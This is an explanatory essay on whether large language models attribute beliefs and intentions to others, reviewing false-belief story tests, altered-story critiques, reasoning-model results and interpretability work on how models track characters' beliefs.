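# Do Language Models Understand Other Agents' Intentions, or Only Repeat Learned Patterns of Words?

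## What is being asked when we ask whether a model understands someone's intentions?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict and explain what they do. Psychologists have studied it in chimpanzees since the 1970s and in children since the 1980s, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer questions about people's motives fluently, but researchers disagree about why. A model may form some representation of what someone believes and wants, or it may reproduce ways of talking about motives that it learned from text.

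In a short story, Priya's colleague Tom is about to give a talk. Priya leaves the room and returns with a glass of water, which she sets beside the lectern. Asked why she did this, a language model will plausibly answer that she wanted to help Tom and thought he might get thirsty while speaking. That is a good answer, but two quite different processes could have produced the same words. The model might have represented Priya as someone with a wish (that Tom be comfortable) and a belief (that speakers get thirsty), and inferred that together these would lead her to fetch water. Or training might have left it with an association between descriptions of someone bringing a speaker water and words about thirst and helpfulness.

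The way developers build language models makes it hard to tell whether a model understands intentions or repeats learned patterns of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that a model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". During the main phase of training, the model predicts each next token from the ones before it, over enormous quantities of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of parameters to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. Reasoning models also learn to produce intermediate tokens before they answer. Every stage of training scores the model's output without checking whether the model represents anyone's mind.

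The training text, though, states people's motives all the time, in novels, news reports, court records and advice columns. The motives usually appear right beside the actions they explain, as in "she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain." A model can get better at guessing the words after "because" by storing which reasons usually go with which actions, or by keeping track of what the character has seen and what she wants. Training favours whatever lowers the error, so we can't tell from the objective alone which of these a given model learned to do. Keller and Eisenmann reject the common argument that a system trained on so simple an objective must be memorising patterns, which they think rests on misconceptions about optimisation. It is equally unsafe to infer from a model's good answers that it understands minds.

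### Belief, desire and intention

A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and a desire is what the agent wants. People use both to explain everyday behavior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Both the desire and the belief are needed to explain her search. If she wanted the phone but believed it was in the car, she would be walking to the car.

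An intention is what an agent is deliberately doing or aiming at, which is narrower than what the agent would like. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, open with a man named Brian who seems interested in asking Lisa to marry him. He talks it over with friends, writes about it in his diary and glows when the topic comes up, but Lisa still cannot tell how serious he is. She has plenty of evidence that he wants to propose, but he intends to only if he has settled on doing it. Intentions also differ from foreseen side effects. A woman who drives to work knows that the car will burn petrol, but that is not her aim.

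The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes three kinds. Priya has an intention for the future if she intends to finish her slides by Friday. She acts with a further intention when she fetches water so that Tom has something to drink. And she acts intentionally when she puts the glass down, as opposed to knocking it off the tray. People who ask "Why did she do that?" normally want to know her further intention. Someone can also act intentionally without acting freely, as a cashier does when emptying the till at gunpoint.

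The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because people can't observe mental states directly and have to infer them, and because people can then use the inferred states to predict behaviour. They thought people attribute purpose or intention more widely than any other mental state, including knowledge and belief. Most later tests nevertheless focused on belief, because testing it avoided a problem in experimental design.

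### Sally, Anne and a horse

An observer can often predict what someone will do without considering that person's mind. Bloom and German (2000) retell this argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*; the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made it in reply to Premack and Woodruff. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person is looking for food. A child who expects that person to look in the basket may be attributing a belief to them, or may simply know where the chocolate is. Both explanations lead to the same prediction because the person's belief is true, so an experimenter needs a person whose belief is false to tell them apart.

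Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. In the simplified version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble, but a child who considers only where the marble is now will say the box. Four-year-olds tend to pass and younger children tend to fail. Leslie (2000) points out that the correct prediction also depends on Sally's desire, since she would have no reason to look anywhere if she did not want the marble.

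The false-belief task rules out one shortcut, answering with the object's real location, but leaves others open. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally. Bloom and German objected that children can also fail the task for reasons that have nothing to do with minds, because they have to follow two characters, remember two locations and set aside what is now true. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although it involves no belief.

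Bloom and German still held that success was informative, and that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be big news. That is reasonable for children and apes, because they have not read the developmental psychology literature, but language models have been trained on it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) observe in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model may have absorbed the stories themselves or a template of their events. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) point out that developmental psychologists controlled for the low-level cues a child might exploit, but had no reason to check whether a test was different enough from everything the child had ever read.

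Researchers studying animal minds faced a similar problem in the early 1900s, when a German horse, Clever Hans, appeared to do arithmetic at public exhibitions by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, and stopped when that person gave small involuntary signs that the taps had reached the right number. Even the trainer did not know he was giving cues. Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and found that Hans failed when he could not see a questioner who knew the answer. More exhibitions of the usual kind could not have revealed this, because Hans would have tapped the same number of times whether he was calculating or watching. For a language model, the equivalent cue would be in the wording. If a story says that a character "leaves the room" just before someone moves an object,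 that strongly hints that the answer is the object's old location.

### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

A language model might answer well because it has learned a verbal pattern in training, an association between wordings and answers that needs no representation of the character's mental state. Or it might have a causal model of the mind, which represents how beliefs and desires together produce actions. Moore and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "associative" and "causal" theory of mind. On the account that Muchovej and colleagues defend, a causal model is distinctive because it uses the same principles to predict actions and to explain them. If a system predicts that Priya will fetch water because she expects Tom to be thirsty, it should also be able to infer from a lectern without water that it did not occur to her that he would be thirsty, or that she did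 not care.

Premack and Woodruff faced the same choice with Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She might have attributed a purpose to the man, or she might equally have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the two explanations, and they warned against treating them as exclusive. They thought that expectations come from existing associations in highly familiar situations and from theories in novel ones. That seems right about people too, since few adults reason about the mind of a driver who brakes at a red light.

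Several positions lie between a stored phrase and a full theory:

- Povinelli and Vonk, in *Chimpanzee minds*, describe "behavioural abstraction". A chimpanzee may form a general category such as "threat display" and learn that charging tends to follow, without any notion of anger or intent. The rule about looking where one last saw a thing is of this sort. It is abstract, it covers new cases, and it contains no beliefs.
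- A model might have many narrow causal models, each sound within one kind of situation and unconnected to the rest. Muchovej and colleagues raise this possibility to explain how a system could match human judgments in one setting and lose its footing in a logically identical one.
- The work might fall to general-purpose machinery. Sahin and colleagues report evidence, from the open models Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, of a mechanism that registers when any representation has gone out of date, whether it is a belief, a photograph or a variable in a computer program.

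The last of these mechanisms fits neither hypothesis well, because it is not a memorised story and is not specific to minds either. It resembles the finding that three-year-olds had as much trouble reasoning about photographs as about beliefs.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about language models partly because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. A person who observes actions A attributes mental states M to whoever performed them, using some mapping f, so that f(A) = M. A model given the same A uses its own mapping f′ to arrive at M′. Researchers may be asking whether M′ = M, meaning that the model gives the answers people give, or whether f′ = f, meaning that it reaches them by the same computation.

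They use multiplication as a comparison. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, for every pair of numbers in the table, but it has not learned to multiply. They also describe a robot built to pass the mirror test, in which an animal with a red mark on its forehead counts as recognising itself if it sees its reflection and touches the mark. The robot passes because an engineer programmed it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would be silly to conclude that the robot recognises itself, and nearly as silly to conclude that the test never measured anything in children.

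Saying that a model "has theory of mind" can mean three things, from weakest to strongest: that its answers match people's, that it also uses the same computation as people, and that this computation is a theory of how minds cause behaviour, run in reverse to infer causes from actions. Hu and colleagues find that most positive reports about language models support only the weakest claim, while most negative reports challenge the stronger ones, so both can be correct.

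There is a practical reason to ask about a model's computation. A lookup table of stored answers fails in any situation it has no entry for, and human social life constantly produces new ones. But nobody is sure what computation humans use to understand each other. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, summarises three main accounts. People may apply something like a scientific theory, simulate others by imagining themselves in the same position, or have a specialised module for the job. Muchovej and colleagues avoid this dispute by not requiring the model's theory to resemble ours. They ask whether the system has any coherent causal model of minds, even one that gives answers no human would give. That question seems more tractable, though it leaves aside whether such a system would really understand anybody.

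### Where the hypotheses come apart

If both hypotheses predict the same answer, that answer cannot help us choose between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a causal model would get the standard Sally story right 97 times in 100 and a learned pattern 95 times. A right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the causal model by 97/95, or about 1.02. If the story were changed so that the causal model would succeed 90 times in 100 and the learned pattern only 10, a right answer would multiply the odds by nine.

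Finding such versions takes some thought, because each shortcut fails on different ones. The table shows the answer each process would produce to the question of where Sally will look.

| Version of the story | Memorised story pattern | Rule: people look where they last saw the thing | Causal model of the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is away when Anne moves the marble to the box | Basket | Basket | Basket |
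| Sally watches the move through a window | Basket | Box | Box |
| Sally is away, but Anne phones and tells her about the move | Basket | Basket | Box |

A collection of narrow models could pass all three. To detect this, a tester would have to use the same structure of beliefs and desires in a setting that looks nothing like baskets and boxes, and check that the answers still correspond. The tester could also change Priya's story so that, on her way out of the room, she hears that Tom has gone home ill and that she must speak in his place. The glass of water would then most likely be for Priya herself, regardless of what usually follows when someone brings water to a lectern.

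A sceptic can always save the pattern hypothesis by extending the rule, for example to say that people look where they last saw a thing or where someone told them it was. After enough extensions, the rule has to cover everything that can change a belief, and it becomes hard to say how it differs from a representation of belief. A wide range of new cases is therefore stronger evidence than any single clever one.

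Besides using cues in the wording, a model can answer correctly by relying on where things usually are. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. If the fork started in the bedroom and Sally moved it to the kitchen, that association would no longer lead to the right answer. The researchers also warn that if developers keep updating a commercial model by adding each published failure to its training data, its scores rise while its method stays the same. Adding entries to a multiplication table similarly provides more answers without changing how they are looked up.

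Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. Altered stories are often longer or stranger, and a model may confuse the characters or get a physical detail wrong even if it represents beliefs correctly. Hu and colleagues therefore ask testers to state what else a task requires and to add control conditions for those requirements. They also want human scores measured on the same items, since people do not always get the altered versions right either.

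## Do right answers to story tests survive when the stories are changed?

The current argument about story tests began in early 2023, when Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of language models (*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, 2023). Twenty followed the Sally story, in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The rest used the "unexpected contents" design, which Josef Perner and colleagues introduced in 1987. In these stories, a character reads the misleading label on a container but has not looked inside. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of the tasks. A 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. The newest model tested, davinci-003, solved 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old.

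Kosinski had made sure that the models could not have memorised his stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, shortly before the models' training data ended. But the models could have learned the plots, since psychologists had been publishing similar stories for decades. The character was also mistaken in all 40 stories, so a model could have got full marks by always answering with the label or the object's old location.

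Reviewers pressed him on this, and he revised the study twice before it appeared in a journal in 2024. In the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each false-belief story came with three controls in which the character's belief was true. In one false-belief story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without opening the bag. In the controls, she looks inside first, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her that the bag holds popcorn and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make four more. Each of the eight stories came with one prompt about what was in the bag and one about what Sam would tell a friend she had found. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

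On this stricter test, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 each solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 passed the popcorn story, but when Sam had already looked into the bag, 11.5% of 1,000 completions still had her tell her friend about chocolate.

The scoring partly explains the drop. A model that answered each prompt correctly 90% of the time, with random errors, would get all 16 prompts right on only about 19% of tasks (0.9^16). So davinci-003 may still have answered most prompts correctly. But its earlier score of 93% clearly depended a good deal on the character being wrong in every story.

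### A bag that anyone can see into

Kosinski added the controls after critics had shown why he needed them. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of the original stories, including the popcorn story, in four ways each and gave them to the same davinci-003 model. In the original popcorn story, the model correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that you can see what is inside.

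Someone who follows what Sam can perceive needs only a few steps to get the new answer. Sam is looking at the bag to read its label, and the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. She therefore believes that the bag holds popcorn, and will probably take the label for a mistake. A system that relies on associations between words would instead answer "chocolate", because that is the word on the label, the sentence about reading the label comes right before the question about belief, and the right answer in nearly every published story of this type is whatever is on the label. The model davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

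Ullman also tried a less direct ending, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and the model has to fill in what she loves eating. davinci-003 gave popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. If the model had assigned Sam one belief, its answers to both endings should have been consistent with that belief. In an earlier version of the prompt, an accidental double space was enough to change the second answer back to chocolate.

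Davinci-003 also failed the other altered versions of this story. It answered "chocolate" when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model answered "basket" (99%). This item is flawed because its last line states that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which could mislead a careful reader too.

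*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked only two of his 40 tasks. Ullman had anticipated this objection. He argued that if a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and report 99% success at multiplying, because the one failure suggests that the machine is using a table of stored answers. This is a good argument against averaging, but only if the machine failed because it lacks the skill being tested, and not because of some other error, such as misreading a digit.

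### Newer models, worse scores

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, addressed the shortage of examples by applying Ullman's alterations across Kosinski's tasks and adding true-belief versions of the label stories, for a total of 183 examples. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unaltered moved-object stories. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and also when the object sat *on* the containers instead of in them, so that anyone walking into the room would see where it was.

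An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored much higher on these two alterations, at 66.7% and 71.4%. Each category had only about fifteen examples, so the percentages are imprecise, but a fall to zero is unlikely to be chance. As the models got better at the standard story, they seem to have become more likely to give its answer even when it no longer applied. This would be expected if part of the improvement came from learning the story.

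Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people seldom write down what is obvious, so training text contains few stories in which someone sees a thing and then believes it is there. Second, developers had trained the newer models to follow instructions helpfully, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, so that a misleading label affects the answer even when the character can't read it.

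The researchers also compared Kosinski's stories with ToMi, an automatically generated collection from 2019 that includes cases where information is missing or repeated. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on comparable questions from ToMi. The researchers doubted the claim that theory of mind had "emerged" in these models without anyone training for it. OpenAI had not published its training data, and had acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test items from BIG-bench, a large public collection of benchmarks. Without access to the data, outsiders could not tell whether an ability had emerged or the model had been trained on similar tests.

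### A perfect score that came from a bias

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. The tests covered false belief, irony, hints, "strange stories" about lies and misunderstandings, and faux pas. The researchers ran each test 15 times on each model, in separate chats. About 50 people took each test for comparison, and 1,907 took part in the study as a whole. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers wrote new items for them with the same logic but different content.

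All three models answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly, as people did. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and its scores were no lower on the new items. This is decent evidence against memorised answers for hints and strange stories, because those tests take free-text answers and each plot is different. Strachan and colleagues considered the evidence weaker for the false-belief test, because its new stories change the names and objects but keep the old structure.

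In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 scored well below people on questions like this, and GPT-3.5 got almost none right. But LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than the human participants, with a perfect score in all but one of its runs.

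Only two of the GPT models' 349 responses claimed that the speaker had known. Nearly all the errors were replies that the story did not give enough information to be sure, which is strictly true. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. It could draw the inference but did not state it when the question called for a plain yes or no.

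The correct answer on the original test was always that the speaker didn't know. A model that always gave that answer would get full marks, so Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the first ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, which implies that she hasn't recognised him. In the second, she asks where the bar is, which implies nothing either way. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is.

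People's answers changed with the ending, and so did GPT-4's. When the stories ended neutrally, as when Amanda only asked about the bar, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. For every story and every ending, including Amanda's question about the bar, it also answered that somebody had said something they shouldn't have. So LLaMA2-70B had the best score on the original test but understood the stories least, while GPT-4 had lost marks for being cautious.

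### Is it mind-reading or physics that fails?

Strachan and colleagues also gave Ullman's alterations to 757 adults. The GPT models again did poorly, but the adults failed half of the alterations too. Nobody would conclude that these adults lack a theory of mind, so it is hard to draw that conclusion about a model from the same failures alone.

Some of the altered stories are also less clear than they look. In one, John comes home and enters a room with a glass chest and a transparent box. In the last sentence, we learn that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Readers who picture him scanning the room will say he thinks the cat is in the box, but those who picture him at the door, or who take the last sentence as a hint, could reasonably say the chest. Ullman reports that davinci-003 still made the error when he added that John looks carefully around the room, which removes most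 of the ambiguity.

Strachan and colleagues raised another difficulty, which is that a transparent container changes the physical situation as well as what the character believes. A test-taker who gives the old answer may have repeated it from the familiar story, or may have missed that the character can see inside the container. If the mistake comes from a lack of physical common sense, the altered story is a poor test of mind-reading.

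Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this directly by adding one missing inference at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per story. GPT-4 scored 20% on the original stories, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" left its score at 20%, and so did adding that anyone could see inside. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that the character looks at it "and recognizes what is inside" raised it to 89.6%.

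Spelling out the step from seeing a thing to knowing what it is helped GPT-4, but spelling out the physics did not. Pi and colleagues tested whether the longer sentence or the mention of a mental process might explain the gain. GPT-4 scored 27% with "recognizes what it says", referring to the label, and 56% with "visualizes what is inside". GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the sentence that helped GPT-4 most.

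Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did something more sophisticated than matching patterns, because the sentences that helped it made the stories no more similar to the published ones. They also think it fell short of a robust theory of mind. The second conclusion seems safer. If a story states that Anna recognises the ice cream in the container, it practically states what she believes, and the model only has to use that belief in its answer. Working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of understanding them, so the objection that these stories test something other than mind-reading does not excuse GPT-4's errors here.

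### Stories that a program searched for

Researchers who alter stories by hand find only the failures they think to look for. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search. Their program builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone news in private. A character can also watch in secret, or be distracted and miss what happens. After each action, the program updates a record of where everything is and what every character believes, and it takes the correct answers from that record. A human annotator agreed with 99 of 100 of these answers. To make the stories hard, the program keeps extending the ones that a chosen model gets wrong.

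On the worst types of story, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. These are the lowest results from 18 types of story, each of which the program had fitted to the weaknesses of the model it was testing, though people often cite them as if they described the models in general. On 1,000 questions drawn at random from all types, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. The search had selected these stories, too, because the model did badly on them. The results show that failures are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on an ordinary story.

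It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from reasoning about minds. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answers depend on which character is asked about from questions that every character would answer the same way. The second kind only requires a model to keep track of events, and a model that fails to do so will naturally make mistakes about what characters believe too. GPT-4o answered 58% of the first kind correctly but only 37% of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

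*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to separate these problems. The tester writes a story's events in a formal planning language, uses software to verify the state of the world after each event, and gives the verified states to the model. If the model's errors disappear, the benchmark was mostly testing whether it could follow the plot. Any errors that remain are better evidence that the model has trouble reasoning about beliefs.

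Sclar and colleagues then used their program to generate about 80,000 questions with answers, and trained a small version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, on them. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with more deeply nested beliefs. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, its score stayed close to zero, possibly because the training stories were short. The model may have learned to track beliefs better, or it may have learned a set of similar plots that includes ToMi's. Either way, a developer can greatly raise a model's score on a benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's items, and checking the training data for exact copies of the test stories would not catch this.

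### Do models that reason first do better?

The models in these experiments mostly answered straight away, whereas newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps first. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They also ran Claude with its reasoning turned off. Because Ullman's stories had been public for years, they wrote one new story for each type of alteration. In one, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads the words "nike shoes" on it.

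The reasoning models got most of the altered label stories right, including those with transparent containers. Claude without reasoning did worse. It answered that Jake would believe the box held Nike shoes, because "the label would override his memory of what he put inside". When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues gave partial credit for such corrections, so the scores are a little high.

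The results on the moved-object stories were different. The table compares the three studies by their scores for the right answer about what the character believes.

| Moved-object story | Ullman: davinci-003 | Shapira and colleagues: GPT-4 | De Haan and colleagues: four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 98% | 97.5% | Full marks for all |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 0% | 83.3% | Full marks for all |
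| Containers are transparent | 0% | 0% | Half marks for GPT-5, zero for the rest |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% | Zero for all |

Over three years, models improved on the version where somebody tells the character about the move, which means the text states what he learns. They barely improved on the version where he would have to notice the object himself. When Claude reasoned about the story with the object on the containers, it called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the old location.

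De Haan and colleagues do not think this shows a model matching a memorised pattern. They argue that the two failed alterations are trivial only for someone who can picture the room, which a model working from text can't easily do. They may be right, but a model that had overlearned the original story would make the same errors, and Claude's remark fits that explanation rather well. Each alteration was tested with only one new story, so odd wording could also be responsible. More broadly, the researchers think reasoning helps a model find answers it could already reach some of the time, but does not give it a new way of thinking about minds.

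Another paper from 2026, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, makes even the gain in robustness less certain. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B generally did no better on theory-of-mind benchmarks than their counterparts without reasoning, and longer reasoning tended to go with wrong answers. The reasoning models did much better on Hi-ToM when the multiple-choice options were removed, so part of their difficulty evidently came from the test's format.

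In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote standard and altered false-belief stories by hand and set out the chains of reasoning that validly lead to each answer. This lets a tester see whether a model reached a correct answer by sound reasoning or through a mistake. Every model they tested did much worse on the altered stories. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised accuracy overall but lowered it on some kinds of alteration, which Nickel and colleagues had not expected. The models' answers generally followed from their steps, but a model that reasons carefully from the standard plot will reach the standard answer even when the story has changed.

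More recent models still make similar errors. *CoMMET*, a benchmark from March 2026, reports near-perfect scores on simple tasks but markedly lower scores on questions that ask why a character did something. On one such question, models typically answered, wrongly, that a character believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake.

### What a sound story test needs

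A right answer to an altered story rules out only the shortcuts that would now give a wrong answer. If Sam's bag is transparent and a model answers "popcorn", it was not just copying the label. But it might have picked the food that the story mentioned first, or learned from Ullman's paper that the answer is reversed when the bag is transparent. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have given a noncommittal reply or read an ambiguous sentence in a way the tester did not intend.

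Testers can guard against memorised answers by using new stories, but these need new plots as well as new names. Ullman declined to publish a program for generating alterations because developers could train on its output. As a result, he could be criticised for testing too little. A large set of stories that the testers keep private would avoid both problems, but it would make their results harder for others to check.

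The stories also need to include characters whose beliefs are true. Generating stories at random will not produce a useful mixture, because in at least 78% of the stories that Sclar and colleagues generated this way, the characters' beliefs never diverged. The best true-belief stories closely resemble the false-belief ones. Strachan and colleagues used a version in which one character leaves and another moves a *different* object, so the first character's belief is still correct.

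Kosinski mentioned popcorn and chocolate equally often in the story and then swapped them, so a model that simply preferred one of the words would fail half the time. When he gave GPT-4 no story, it tended to say the bag was full of gems or money, so its answers about snacks must have come from the story.

A story's wording can also give away the answer more subtly. Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stanczak, in *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, analysed six models on 2,860 stories and found accuracies of 74–95% on complex stories that described mental states explicitly, but 51–77% on simpler stories that left them implicit. People don't show this advantage with complex language. A test full of phrases like "she thinks" and "he doesn't know" may therefore overstate what a model can work out from events alone.

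Testers should also ask about the plain facts of each story, and count an error about beliefs only when the model gets the facts right. They should ask the question in more than one form, as Strachan and colleagues did with the faux pas stories, and include some cases where "can't tell" is the right answer.

Even with all these controls, a model might pass a test by using learned associations that nobody has thought of. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski's study, that researchers on animal minds have long had this problem. Those researchers have dealt with it by gradually building a case from many experiments that rule out different alternative explanations, and Pang and colleagues recommend the same for language models.

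## How does a model keep track of what each character in a story believes?

A tester who alters a story sees only the model's answer. If a developer has published the model's parameters, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes before answering, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used this method to trace how a model works out what a character in a short story believes. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues asked whether models use the same parts for things without minds, such as photographs.

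### Layers, attention heads and patching

A model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, the open model that Prakash and colleagues examined most closely, has 80 layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each token accumulates what the model has computed there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the top layer, the vector at the last token determines which token the model will produce next.

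An attention head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives most weight to the closest matches, and copies information from them into the current token's vector. It cannot use information from later tokens, so when the model processes a sentence about Carla filling a cup, it has no information about which question will follow. The model therefore has to store what it computes where a later head can retrieve it.

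Researchers can look for beliefs in these vectors by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could predict both what the protagonist of a false-belief story believed and what the reader knew to be true. Steering the models along the directions the probes had found changed the models' scores, even on tasks the probes had not been trained for. But the models represented the protagonist's belief less stably than the reader's view. Changes of wording that should have made no difference affected the representation of the protagonist's belief, so the activations showed the same brittleness that testers had found in models' answers.

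Probes and steering can show that a model holds information about a belief and that this information affects its answers, but not how the model computes it. Activation patching comes closer to showing how. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes, the copied activations carried something that the answer depends on. Prakash and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B what Bob believed in a story that never mentioned Bob, and the model answered "unknown". When they copied in the activations for Bob's name from a story that did include him, the answer changed to "beer". Repeating the test at every layer shows where the model holds the information, and carefully chosen prompts can also show what the information is.

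### Bob, Carla and two drinks

In the main story, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes is in one of the containers. It also says that a character has beliefs only about actions he or she performed or could observe, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. Prakash and colleagues generated many such stories from lists of names, objects and contents. Llama-3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 72% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1% for an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

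Suppose that the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On the account that Prakash and colleagues propose, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob gets the label "first character" and Carla "second character", whatever their names are. The researchers call these labels ordering IDs.
2. It binds each drink to a character and a container. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the coffee itself, "second drink".
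3. When the question arrives, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there match this pair against the pairs stored at the two drinks, find the match at "coffee", and bring back the label "second drink".
4. It uses that label to find the drink that carries it, and copies the word "coffee" from there into the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model has already put one copy of a label beside information it may need and another copy where it will need that information. The copies work like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket. One half stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other, so the attendant can find the coat just by matching the numbers, even though they don't describe it.

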